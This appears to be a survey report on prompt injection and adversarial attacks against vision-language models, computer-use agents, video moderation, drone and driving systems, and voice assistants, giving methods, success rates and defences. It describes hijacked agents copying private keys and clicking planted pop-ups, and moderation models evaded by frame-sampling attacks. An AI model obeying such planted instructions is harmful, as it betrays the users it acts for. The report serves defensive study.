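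| Degradation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters 6 pixels high | 0% → 2% | 0% → 2% | 44% → 58% | 54% → 64% |
| Letters 8 pixels high | 0% → 10% | 0% → 8% | 88% → 82% | 68% → 64% |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0% → 16% | 0% → 22% | 78% → 72% | 40% → 54% |
| Heavy blur | 0% → 10% | 0% → 28% | 52% → 72% | 44% → 54% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0% → 8% | 0% → 14% | 86% → 74% | 76% → 64% |

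The zeros for GPT-4o and Claude arise because the researchers kept only requests that worked as text on both models and failed on both as degraded images. Models can answer differently from one run to the next, so some of these images might have succeeded on a second try without any perturbation. The researchers do not report checking this. They did not select for failure on Mistral and Qwen, where the success rate rose in five comparisons and fell in the other five.

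The reasons for failure are better evidence that the perturbation makes the text readable again. With 6-pixel letters, GPT-4o could not read 35 of the 50 original images and refused 10. After the perturbation, it could not read 10 and refused 28. The text had become readable, but the model's safety training blocked nearly all of the requests. On the heavily blurred images, Claude's empty replies fell from 39 to 14, and 14 requests succeeded. With rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19, which suggests that the perturbation may sometimes make the model less likely to refuse as well as making the text easier to read.

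Press coverage claimed more than the paper did. Underhill (2026), in *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models*, quotes Cisco's Amy Chang on "tiny, imperceptible tweaks" and reports that the images can evade OCR filters. The paper describes no test with human viewers, and the researchers say they did not evaluate detection-based defences. With a limit of 32/255, the change itself may be visible. Concealment would depend mainly on whether people can read the words in the altered image, which remains untested.

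These were also jailbreaks, so the paper does not test whether a blurred instruction planted by a third party could override a user's question.

### Showing users what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system has to transform an image, it should show the user the result, even in command-line tools. Either measure removes the mismatch between the image the user sees and the one the model receives, which a scaling attack needs. In Vertex AI Studio, for example, a preview of the shrunken image would have shown the instruction to anyone who looked.

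A preview offers no protection if nobody looks at it, which may happen when a coding assistant retrieves images from a repository on its own. It also doesn't help much with faint text, which is just as faint in the preview. A size limit doesn't help much with faint text either, and users have to shrink large photographs themselves. Their software may make the hidden text visible when it shrinks the image, but they then have a chance to see it before uploading the file.

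Developers who need automatic shrinking can choose a safer method. Quiring and colleagues found that averaging all the pixels in each area gives strong protection, though it can blur the picture and leave traces of the attack that confuse a classifier. They also designed a filter that replaces each pixel the scaling method would use with the median of its neighbours. An attacker would have to change about half of those neighbours to control the median, which tends to be visible.

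*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) then presented two techniques for bypassing these defences. It uses scaling to strengthen black-box searches for perturbations, so it is unclear whether the techniques could also hide a readable sentence. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of scaling algorithm for protection, because scaling attacks are not limited to the common methods.

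Software can also look for signs of manipulation. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole shrunken picture, even when the attacker adapts to the detector. It also reports strong results when the attacker changes only a small part of the picture, which is closer to adding a line of text, but the abstract claims success against adaptive attackers only when they replace the whole picture.

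Trail of Bits considers it most important to limit what a hidden instruction can do. Text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. This protection works however the attacker hid the text, and it would have given the Gemini CLI user a chance to stop the calendar theft. It is weaker when the instruction alters work the user has already requested. In DeepKeep's example, the developer had asked the model to change the website, and the attacker's login system was part of that change.

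## Agents that operate a computer from screenshots

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The screenshots contain whatever is on the screen, including advertisements, messages from strangers and sellers' photographs. The agent takes new screenshots as it works, often with nobody watching, so an attacker may get many chances during one task. But changing the model's output does damage only if other software turns that output into an action and the action works.

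### From the model's output to an effect

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe one step of such an agent with three equations:

yₜ = M(Iₜ ⊕ δ, b, hₜ)

aₜ = P(yₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ)

At step t, the model M receives the user's task b, the history hₜ of earlier steps, and the screenshot Iₜ, which contains the attacker's patch δ. The model outputs text yₜ. A parser P, an ordinary program, looks for a command in that text and converts it into an action aₜ, such as a click at a certain point. Carrying out the action (T) changes the computer's state from Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁.

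For example, an attacker might want the agent to copy the user's private key, a file that gives access to other machines. The attack fails if the model carries on with the user's task despite the patch, or if it puts the copying command inside an explanation, where the parser does not recognise it. Even if the parser accepts the command, the agent may type it into the browser instead of the terminal, the window for written commands.

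Liu and colleagues measured how often attacks got past each stage. The agent worked on harmless user tasks, such as recording the computer's Python version. During each task, it visited a GitHub project page or a copy of a Chinese programming blog, where the attacker controlled one image of 700 by 500 pixels. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to about 32/255. The team combined 15 harmful goals, two pages and four user tasks into 120 cases and ran each case once on each of five open models, for a total of 600 runs.

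A case passed the output stage if the model's output contained the whole target command. It passed the action stage if the parser recognised the target action, opening a terminal and entering that command. It passed the effect stage if the computer's final state showed the intended change, such as a copied key or a stopped service.

| Model | Target command in output | Target action parsed | Intended effect |
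|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

More than half of the 122 successful attacks were on Qwen3.5-4B. On the other four models together, 11.5% of attacks had the intended effect. UI-TARS produced the attacker's command every time but never achieved the intended effect, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same actions. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the parser could not use, and EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page.

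None of these failures came from a defence. An agent that clicked more accurately might have completed more of the attacks, although the larger Qwen model was less vulnerable than the smaller one. In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file and then returned to installing the program the user had asked for, so a user who checked only the result would have found the program installed.

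The attacker in this experiment had access to the weights of every target model and optimised a separate patch for each. The patch also had to stay in its original position. In one test it produced the target command in 11 of 12 cases at that position and in none of 96 cases at eight other positions. On a real website, scrolling or a different window size could move the patch. The results therefore provide little evidence about commercial agents.

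The paper is also unclear about whether the 84.5% was measured on live web pages or stored screenshots. It lists the figure among the live results but elsewhere describes the output stage as an offline measurement. If the team used stored screenshots, some of the drop to 47.0% reflects small changes in how the live page looked, not just outputs that the parser rejected.

### Pop-ups that agents click

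An attacker without access to a model's weights can still attack an agent by putting readable words on the screen. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) did this in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, using pop-ups that an experienced user would recognise and ignore. They tested agents running on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attempted 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld, a test of computer use, and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena, which has shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites.

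On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. This rate covers only the action stage, because the researchers discarded each click and the experiment did not install malware or open malicious sites.

Each pop-up included a short summary of the user's request, which gave the attacker a large advantage. Someone who buys an advertising slot would have to guess the request. When a language model guessed it from the rest of the screen, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93% to 54% with screenshots alone, and from 92% to 34% when the agent also received numbered labels and a text description of the items on the screen. On the web tasks, the rate against GPT-4o fell from 62% to 8%.

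A low rate per step can still be dangerous in a long task. In one test, the researchers reminded GPT-4 Turbo at every step to ignore pop-ups, then reworded the pop-ups to get around the reminder. The agent clicked in only 10.4% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 44% of tasks. If every step carries the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one click in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10.4%, this reaches 42% after five steps.

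A single system-prompt warning to ignore pop-ups did even less, leaving GPT-4 Turbo's rate at 96%. Adding a warning to ignore instructions to click reduced the rate to 52%. Reading the agent's written reasoning would not catch every attack either. In one case, the agent named the correct field on an airline's website in its reasoning but clicked where the pop-up had told it to.

### A seller's photograph

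*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker less control over the page. The attacker was an ordinary user of a website, such as a seller, and could alter only one of their own pictures, by up to 16/256. The picture took up less than 5% of the page. In 200 tasks based on VisualWebArena, the attacker tried to make the agent take a specific action, such as adding an item to the cart or leaving a comment. Every test began on the page with the altered picture, so the attack success rates don't account for the chance that an agent never visits that page.

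Some web agents use a smaller captioning model to describe each picture in words, and the main model receives these captions along with the screenshot. If the captioning model is open, an attacker can optimise a perturbation to the picture that makes the captioning model produce a chosen caption, which can pass a written instruction to the main model. The captioning model produced the chosen caption in 92% of cases, and an agent running on GPT-4o then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, compared with 67% for the older GPT-4V.

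Without an open captioning model, the attacker had to optimize the image against four CLIP encoders and rely on the attack transferring to GPT-4o. The success rate was 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when it received only the page. In a simpler simulation, the attack worked less well when the picture was smaller relative to the screen or when nearby text described it correctly. At the largest relative picture size, adding a correct description cut the success rate from 55% to 38%.

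Wu and colleagues also had the main model describe each picture separately and replace any caption that disagreed with its description. This cut the success rate of the attack on the captioning model to nearly zero, but it required an extra request for every picture, and 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. An attacker could also target the new descriptions. The CLIP attack had corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, which Wu and colleagues treat as an upper limit on how often targeting the descriptions would succeed.

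### Written instructions followed to the end

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents tried to carry out planted instructions and how often they succeeded. Its 306 test cases used copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, where the instructions appeared in pop-ups, and imitations of a messaging service and an email client, where they appeared in messages. The instructions were plainly visible and told the agent, for example, to upload a private document or delete a file. Three language models classified whether the agent had attempted the task and whether it had completed it. Their majority verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

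The team tested two computer-use agents and six browser-only agents. The table gives the completed attacks for four of the eight.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messaging | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
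| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The browser agents could also read the instructions in the pages' code, so the rates near 100% do not measure attacks through images alone. The computer-use agents worked from screenshots, and Anthropic had added a layer of protection to the software around them. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap between the two rows for Sonnet 3.7.

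Claude Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable than the older Sonnet 3.5 on the three websites. Sonnet 3.5 often recognised the attack there and declined, while Sonnet 3.7 tried more of the tasks. A warning in the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of model and website and raised them for others.

How often the agent attempted the planted task depended heavily on what the user had asked it to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Sending something out fits naturally with replying. The user's tasks in *AgentHijack* may have helped the attacker in the same way, because all four required the agent to open a terminal and enter a command.

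### How far newer models have improved

Two of these attacks did much worse when Chen and colleagues tested them on models from 2026. Wu and colleagues' transfer attack, ARE, never succeeded, and plain instructions in the style of VPI-Bench seldom triggered tool calls on commercial models. These tests did not use a browsing agent, so they do not repeat the original experiments. Chen and colleagues did not test the pop-up attack, which they consider narrower because it only redirects a click.

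According to VentureBeat, the developer's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports tests of attacks on the model while it operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

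Repeated attempts clearly helped the attacker, but less than they would have if every case had been equally vulnerable. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attack would have succeeded in 86% of cases within ten attempts. It succeeded in a smaller share even after 200 attempts, so some cases probably resisted the attack however often it was repeated.

Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that adapted to the target and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without added safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These percentages count individual attacks, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher. They are not comparable with the 57.1% for Opus 4.6.

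In newer results, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more resistant to attacks across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder cites a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5, but that figure comes from browser scenarios, so it does not show how the model would do with a whole desktop.

OpenAI and Google published fewer prompt-injection results than Anthropic in the first half of 2026. A comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave separate results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. The published results are grouped by where the agent was working, not by whether the instruction reached it as text or as an image. The computer-use figures come closest to a success rate for image attacks because those agents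 work from screenshots, but they do not separate attacks that use readable words from attacks that use perturbations.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Attackers have begun to plant instructions for agents on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google examined an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. The article gives only the relative increase, not how common these instructions are.

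Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete details for a PayPal payment, addressed to agents that can spend money. Another page was designed to steer agents towards a donation link. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and the article does not report that any agent carried out the planted instructions. ilSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco* reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, dates the first large-scale attacks of this kind to late 2025. These attacks included attempts to get advertisements past automated checks and to extract system prompts.

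The planted instructions that Help Net Security describes were text. Some were a single pixel high or stored in parts of a page's code that never appear on the screen, so those could not affect an agent that works only from screenshots. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using an image to take over someone's agent. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because Forcepoint's search looked for suspicious phrases in text and would have missed the same words in a picture.

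The known image attacks on products, such as the faint text that misled the Comet browser, are demonstrations by researchers. Demonstrations using text rather than images have gone further. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that researchers at the security company Zenity asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the page made Atlas's agent open the user's WhatsApp account and invite every contact to sign up too. OpenAI received the findings in January 2026 and said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections.

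### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training a model to recognise attacks reduces the likelihood. Developers can also limit the damage with measures that still work when the model is fooled.

The simplest defence is to give the agent access only to what its task requires. In *AgentHijack*, blocking the terminal would have stopped the attacks, but also all four of the user's tasks. Blocking access to the private key would have prevented the key's theft without affecting those tasks. Chen and colleagues' attack on OpenClaw similarly depended on the agent's permission to rewrite its own configuration.

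Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works while its user is away, has several such limits. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), the agent has no access to passwords or sign-in tokens. When a website needs a password, the user types it into a separate form, which sends it encrypted to the browser. Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even with the user's approval. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

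For actions that are sometimes legitimate, the software can ask the user first. Duet needs the user's approval for every payment, and the request shows the action, its destination and its content. The request appears outside the model, so nothing on a web page can answer it. But the protection depends on the user reading the request, and Anthropic acknowledges that people who get too many requests learn to approve them without thinking.

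An agent can also bypass confirmation by acting through another system. Zenity's researchers had Atlas put a tablet in an Amazon shopping cart, and OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then told Atlas to ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to buy the tablet, and the assistant placed the order.

Duet and Gemini also use a separate automated check on proposed actions. Wu and colleagues' experiments show that such a check can make an agent less safe if the attacker can influence it too. They added a second model that reviewed the agent's work and could send it back for another attempt. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when this reviewer received a clean caption, but rose to 36% when it received the attacker's caption. A model that scored possible actions in advance had a similar effect, with rates of 26% for the clean caption and 38% for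 the attacker's.

A stricter approach tracks where information came from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft method based on information flow control. In general, such a system labels data by source and applies the same label to anything derived from it. A fixed rule can then block, for example, a payment to an account number that came from an unknown web page. The rule applies whether or not the model detects anything suspicious.

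Screenshots make this labelling difficult. A program that receives an email as text can label the sender's words separately from the buttons around them, but a screenshot combines both in one picture. If the system labels the whole picture untrusted, almost every later click depends on untrusted data, and the rule could block the user's own task. If it labels only part of the picture, other software must reliably determine which pixels a stranger controls.

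Safeguards that limit the damage from an attack are harder to evaluate than a model's resistance to attack. Anthropic's figures for its browser extension compare whole sets of safeguards, so they do not show how much each one contributes. A useful test would also count how many legitimate tasks each limit blocks and how often users approve a harmful action when prompted.

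## Video and camera feeds, from sampled frames to road signs

A vision-language model that takes video as input usually receives only a small part of the footage that a person would watch. A ten-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames. A model that samples 64 evenly spaced frames receives one about every 9.4 seconds and never receives the other 17,936.

### How video models choose and compress frames

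Models skip frames because a language model can process only so much at once. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, write the limit as

N · P + L ≤ B

where N is the number of frames, P the number of vectors per frame, L the length of the user's text in tokens, and B the most the model can take in. Suppose the encoder produces a 14-by-14 grid of vectors, or 196 per frame. The whole ten-minute clip would come to about 3.5 million vectors, and 64 frames come to 12,544. Many models then compress each frame further, for example by averaging every two-by-two block of vectors. That leaves 49 per frame and 3,136 for the clip.

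Most video models sample frames at even intervals, taking either a fixed number per video or a fixed number per second. Some drop frames that look alike. Others use prompt-guided sampling, in which a smaller model scores many candidate frames for relevance to the user's question and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

With N evenly spaced frames in a video of T seconds, a segment of d seconds that is shorter than the gap between frames can contain at most one sampled frame. If the segment starts at a random moment, the chance that it contains one is

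d · N / T

If a system samples 64 evenly spaced frames, the chance that one falls within a given four-second segment is 43% in a ten-minute video and 7% in an hour-long one. A person watching the whole video would see the entire segment.

Conversely, a viewer may miss a frame that the model samples, because one frame stays on screen for only a thirtieth of a second. That frame is 1/18,000 of the video but 1/64 of the model's visual input. An attacker who inserts one frame at random has only a 0.36% chance of hitting a sampled position, but evenly spaced positions are predictable, and some systems always include the first and last frames.

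Researchers have tested the first mismatch much more thoroughly than the second. Cao and colleagues excluded single-frame flashes because they wanted the content to be obvious to people.

### Harmful content that models do not report

Cao and colleagues inserted harmful clips into 200 ordinary videos, using ten clips each of violence, crime and pornography. They then asked five open models directly whether the video contained that kind of content. The table shows the average rate of "no" answers across the five models.

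| How the harmful clip appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small picture in one corner throughout | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Half-transparent layer over the whole video | 93% | 82% | 93% |

The paper mainly examines summaries that leave out harmful content. A direct question should be an easier test because it specifies what to look for. Even when a model answered yes, it could give little detail about what it had found. In one case, it placed a four-second assault almost 103 minutes into a video less than three minutes long.

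A high omission rate could also mean that a model rarely recognises such content in any video. The team largely ruled this out for LLaVA-Video-7B by enlarging the corner picture to a quarter of the frame, which brought the omission rate below 20%. The paper reports no check at that size for the other four models.

Skipped frames cannot explain all the omissions. A model that takes 16 frames from a two-minute video samples one every 7.5 seconds, so it should get a frame from a four-second clip about half the time. The corner picture and the transparent layer were in every frame, and the models still usually missed them. The corner picture covered 4% of the frame, or about 2 of the 49 vectors left after compression.

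Some of the information seems to get lost after the encoder. Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its encoder alone on 100 harmful videos of each kind. The encoder's output was enough to identify considerably more of the harmful videos than the full model did, and the two did about equally well on harmless ones.

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested whether cleaning the sampled frames would help. They applied eleven defences, such as compression and noise removal, to videos that had already fooled five open models. The models then detected 4.9% of the clips meant to escape sampling and 3.0% of those placed in a corner or a transparent layer. A defence designed for video did no better. It relies on smooth motion between frames, but the sampled frames can be seconds apart.

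Zhu and colleagues then removed the models' compression step and repeated part of the test with two of the defences. Detection of the corner and transparent clips rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. They take this as confirmation that compression discards the evidence, but the models still missed 89% of the videos, so compression can explain only part of the failure. All the test videos were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes would make models flag more harmless ones.

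### Hiding a clip from prompt-guided sampling

Prompt-guided sampling should help a moderation system, because a question about violence raises the scores of violent frames. In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), inserting a harmful clip without further changes fooled models that sample evenly spaced frames about 90% of the time, but only 16.7% of the time with FRAG, a sampler that ranks frames by relevance alone. The paper then presents PoisonVID, an attack on the frame scores.

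PoisonVID adds the same perturbation δ to every frame of the harmful clip, with a budget of 8/255. If r is the relevance score, fⱼ a harmful frame and qₖ one of several descriptions of the event, the attacker tries to

minimise the average of r(fⱼ + δ, qₖ) over all j and k, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

The clip still looks violent to a person, but the sampler treats it as irrelevant and forwards other frames instead. The attacker computes the perturbation δ on public models and needs no access to the target system.

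The team combined three prompt-guided samplers with six open models. On average across six kinds of harmful content, the models failed to recognise the inserted event in 84% to 97% of videos, depending on the sampler and model. With two of the samplers, the number of harmful frames selected fell from 3.5–3.8 out of 4 to 1.0–1.5.

The experiment replaced the models' usual samplers. Qwen3-VL, for example, normally takes up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames, or one every 0.3 seconds in a ten-minute clip, so PoisonVID has no ranking to attack. Cao and colleagues excluded commercial models because those also space frames evenly, as far as their developers have disclosed. The results therefore concern a method that developers might adopt to fix the sampling problem and don't measure the risk to current commercial services.

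### False scenes and planted instructions

Other attacks try to change what a model describes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports perturbations that make a model describe one video as if it were another. With perturbations limited to just 1/255, content from the attacker's chosen video appeared in the model's answers for 70.3% of the video pairs, and 35.9% met a stricter test of success. In one example, a model shown a cat video described someone pouring and scraping sauce but also mentioned the patterned tiles behind the cat.

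Sampling more frames did little to weaken this attack, but it did weaken another that optimised the perturbation for the model's final output. The extra frames may have weakened the second attack by giving the model more evidence of the original scene. *VidDoS* (2026), which describes perturbations that make video models write extremely long answers, similarly explains that sampling and averaging dilute faint noise spread across the frames.

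In the cat experiment, the researchers fed the perturbed frames directly into the model. They did not test whether the perturbation would survive the re-encoding that video platforms routinely apply to uploads.

Some video perturbations also work on models other than the one they were made on. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes attacks that need only an open video encoder to work on models built from it, and tests them on 24 video tasks. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) reports perturbations that lower the accuracy of several video models. These can fail when a model doesn't need the video to answer, as in one example where the model still explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly.

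Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a test of planted instructions in images, video and sound. In the video version, black text on a white background appears for three seconds at the start, middle or end of an ordinary clip. The text is an instruction to print a set of random strings instead of answering the user. A viewer would easily notice three seconds of text, so this does not test the single-frame attack either.

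The study mainly aimed to develop a defence. Lu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Qwen2-VL-7B to tell whether it was following the user or the planted text. The classifiers were almost always right, partly because the researchers had already added one answer or the other to the input. More convincingly, shifting the model's internal state in the direction the classifiers had identified changed which instruction it followed. A strong enough shift stopped every attack but also made the model answer the user's own questions less accurately. The full defence therefore searches for a direction that reduces accuracy less, and applies the shift only when it detects a planted instruction.

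There is much less evidence on planted instructions in video than in still images. No published video study appears to match Chen and colleagues' document tests, in which written words made commercial models issue exact tool calls. Much of the 2026 research on video concerns jailbreaks instead. *TempJail* (2026) studies harmful requests spread over a series of subtitles. *SceneJail* (2026) tests how the surrounding scene affects whether a model complies, using six open and two proprietary models.

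One of these jailbreak studies suggests that results for still images may understate the risk from video. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) compared videos with frames from the same videos submitted as separate images. The videos consistently produced higher attack success rates. Moving footage also worked better than a static picture shown as a video, and adding frames to the static version made no difference.

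### Signs placed in a camera's view

An attacker who cannot alter a video file may still control something in front of the camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs with readable words to mislead vision-language models that guide drones and vehicles. Their attacker knows the model's task and system prompt and can send it test images, but does not know its weights.

The team tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for an emergency landing, using images from a simulator. In the second, also simulated, a drone had to find a police car, and the attacker labelled an ordinary car as one. In the third, a driving system called DriveLM chose a car's next action from real street photographs after the researchers had digitally added the sign to them.

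In a hardware test, the researchers placed printed signs in front of a small robot car, either on a second robot blocking its path or beside it. The correct command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the car to proceed. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer with and without a sign. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-8B |
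|---|---|---|
| Choose a rooftop | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Find the police car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Choose a driving action | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time in the driving task, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The image sets were also small, with just over 100 images collected in total, and both models are now old.

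In the robot test, GPT-4o recognised the vehicle ahead and wrote in its explanation that moving forward could cause a collision. It still told the car to proceed, because it took the sign as evidence that this was safe.

### Making one sign work from many viewpoints

A moving camera sees a sign from changing distances and angles, so a sign designed for a single photograph may soon stop working. Burbano and colleagues therefore designed each sign for a whole set of images. If g(Iᵢ, π) is image i with a sign whose wording and colours are π, p is the model's prompt and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants, the search tries to

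maximise the number of images i for which M(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ

A language model first suggests short phrases and revises them based on the target's responses. A second search then tries combinations of phrases and colours and gradually concentrates on those that work best. For the drone tasks, the images came from randomly varied positions and camera angles along a simulated flight path.

In the landing task, a sign designed for many views misled GPT-4o much more often on new images than signs designed for one view. The single-view signs misled it in 84.4% of cases on the view they were designed for, but only 48.4% on new images. The many-view sign misled it in 72.8% of cases on the images used to design it and 71.4% on new ones. It also kept working with artificial rain added.

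Wording mattered most in this task. On GPT-4o, attacks with poor wording and optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for good wording with plain colours and 72.8% when both were optimised together. On another model, LLaVA-1.6, an unreadable patch optimised with gradients succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image and in 40% when it covered 64%.

### Whether the model controls the vehicle

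A misleading sign is most dangerous when the model's answer goes straight to the steering or flight controller. If the model only advises, a person or a separate program can reject the answer. The experiments in *CHAI* mostly measured the models' answers and seldom what a vehicle then did.

The driving task used recorded photographs, so no car moved. The police-car task measured whether the model identified the wrong vehicle, and a human operator could check that advice. The robot car was set up to take commands from the model, but the reported rates come from photographs taken with its camera, not from counting collisions.

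Only one test covered the full loop from camera to movement. In a flight simulator, the model chose where a drone would land. It always chose the clear rooftop when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered rooftop in 92% of runs when a sign was placed there. The attack can therefore work despite continuous changes in height, angle and lighting, at least in simulation.

The paper doesn't describe any separate sensor or program that could overrule the model in these tests, so the rates don't measure how often a sign would cause an accident in a vehicle with independent collision avoidance.

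### Denser sampling, random sampling and other sensors

Taking more frames is the most direct way to catch short clips. At one frame a second, the ten-minute video yields 600 frames, and any four-second segment appears in about four of them. This produces more than nine times as many vectors as 64 frames would. Denser sampling also does little to help detect a picture in the corner or a transparent layer, which is already in every frame.

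Random sampling helps against an attacker who knows the spacing between sampled frames. If the positions are fixed, the attacker can place a four-second clip between two sampled frames so that the model never receives it. If the system picks one random frame from each 9.4-second interval, it has a 38% to 43% chance of sampling a frame from the clip, wherever the clip is. Five independent passes would raise the chance above 90%, but the model would have to process five times as many frames. Even when the model receives a frame from the clip, it may still fail to report what the frame shows.

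For prompt-guided samplers, Cao and colleagues recommend varying the number of frames selected and checking a random sample of the discarded frames. Both measures require some of the computation that this kind of sampling is meant to save. The most effective of the seven defences they tested was to combine relevance scores from several models, which lowered PoisonVID's average success rate from 93.2% to 77.5%. An attacker could respond by optimising against those models too.

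Shrinking the video weakened PoisonVID more than any of these defences did. In a separate test, reducing the video to a height of 360 pixels cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 46%, while standard video compression cut it only to 83%. Shrinking a video also removes detail that a moderator may need, and an attacker could design the perturbation to survive the shrinking.

Adversarial road signs are harder to filter out because vehicles need to read legitimate ones. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car that ignored all text could not follow a road worker's sign. Accepting instructions only from approved people might work in a home, but not on a public street, where a car has to respond to strangers.

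A cross-check with another sensor avoids having to decide which signs to trust. A distance sensor doesn't read text, so a fixed rule that stops the vehicle when the sensor detects an obstacle would have prevented the collision in the robot test, regardless of the model's output. This check requires extra hardware and causes unnecessary stops, and researchers have shown that attackers can feed false readings to laser sensors as well. A distance sensor also can't distinguish a police car from an ordinary car with a false label, which would require a different check, such as comparing the car's location with police records.

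## Sounds that redirect voice assistants

Sound-based attacks on voice assistants are older than audio-language models. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers gave assistants commands that people could not understand, could not hear or heard as a different sentence. These attacks targeted the software that turns speech into text, unlike cloned voices, which are meant to deceive people.

### Hidden, ultrasonic and disguised commands

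Speech recognisers of that period reduced a recording to a summary of its dominant frequencies and worked only from that summary. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) reduced spoken commands in a similar way, rebuilt a sound from what was left and added noise. This removed details that help people understand speech but that the recogniser ignored. They adjusted the process by trial and error until people struggled to understand the command but the recogniser still accepted it.

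The team played the commands from loudspeakers in a room with background noise, about three metres from two phones that used Google's recogniser. They also asked online workers to transcribe the recordings. The table shows how often the phones and the workers recognised each command.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
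| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

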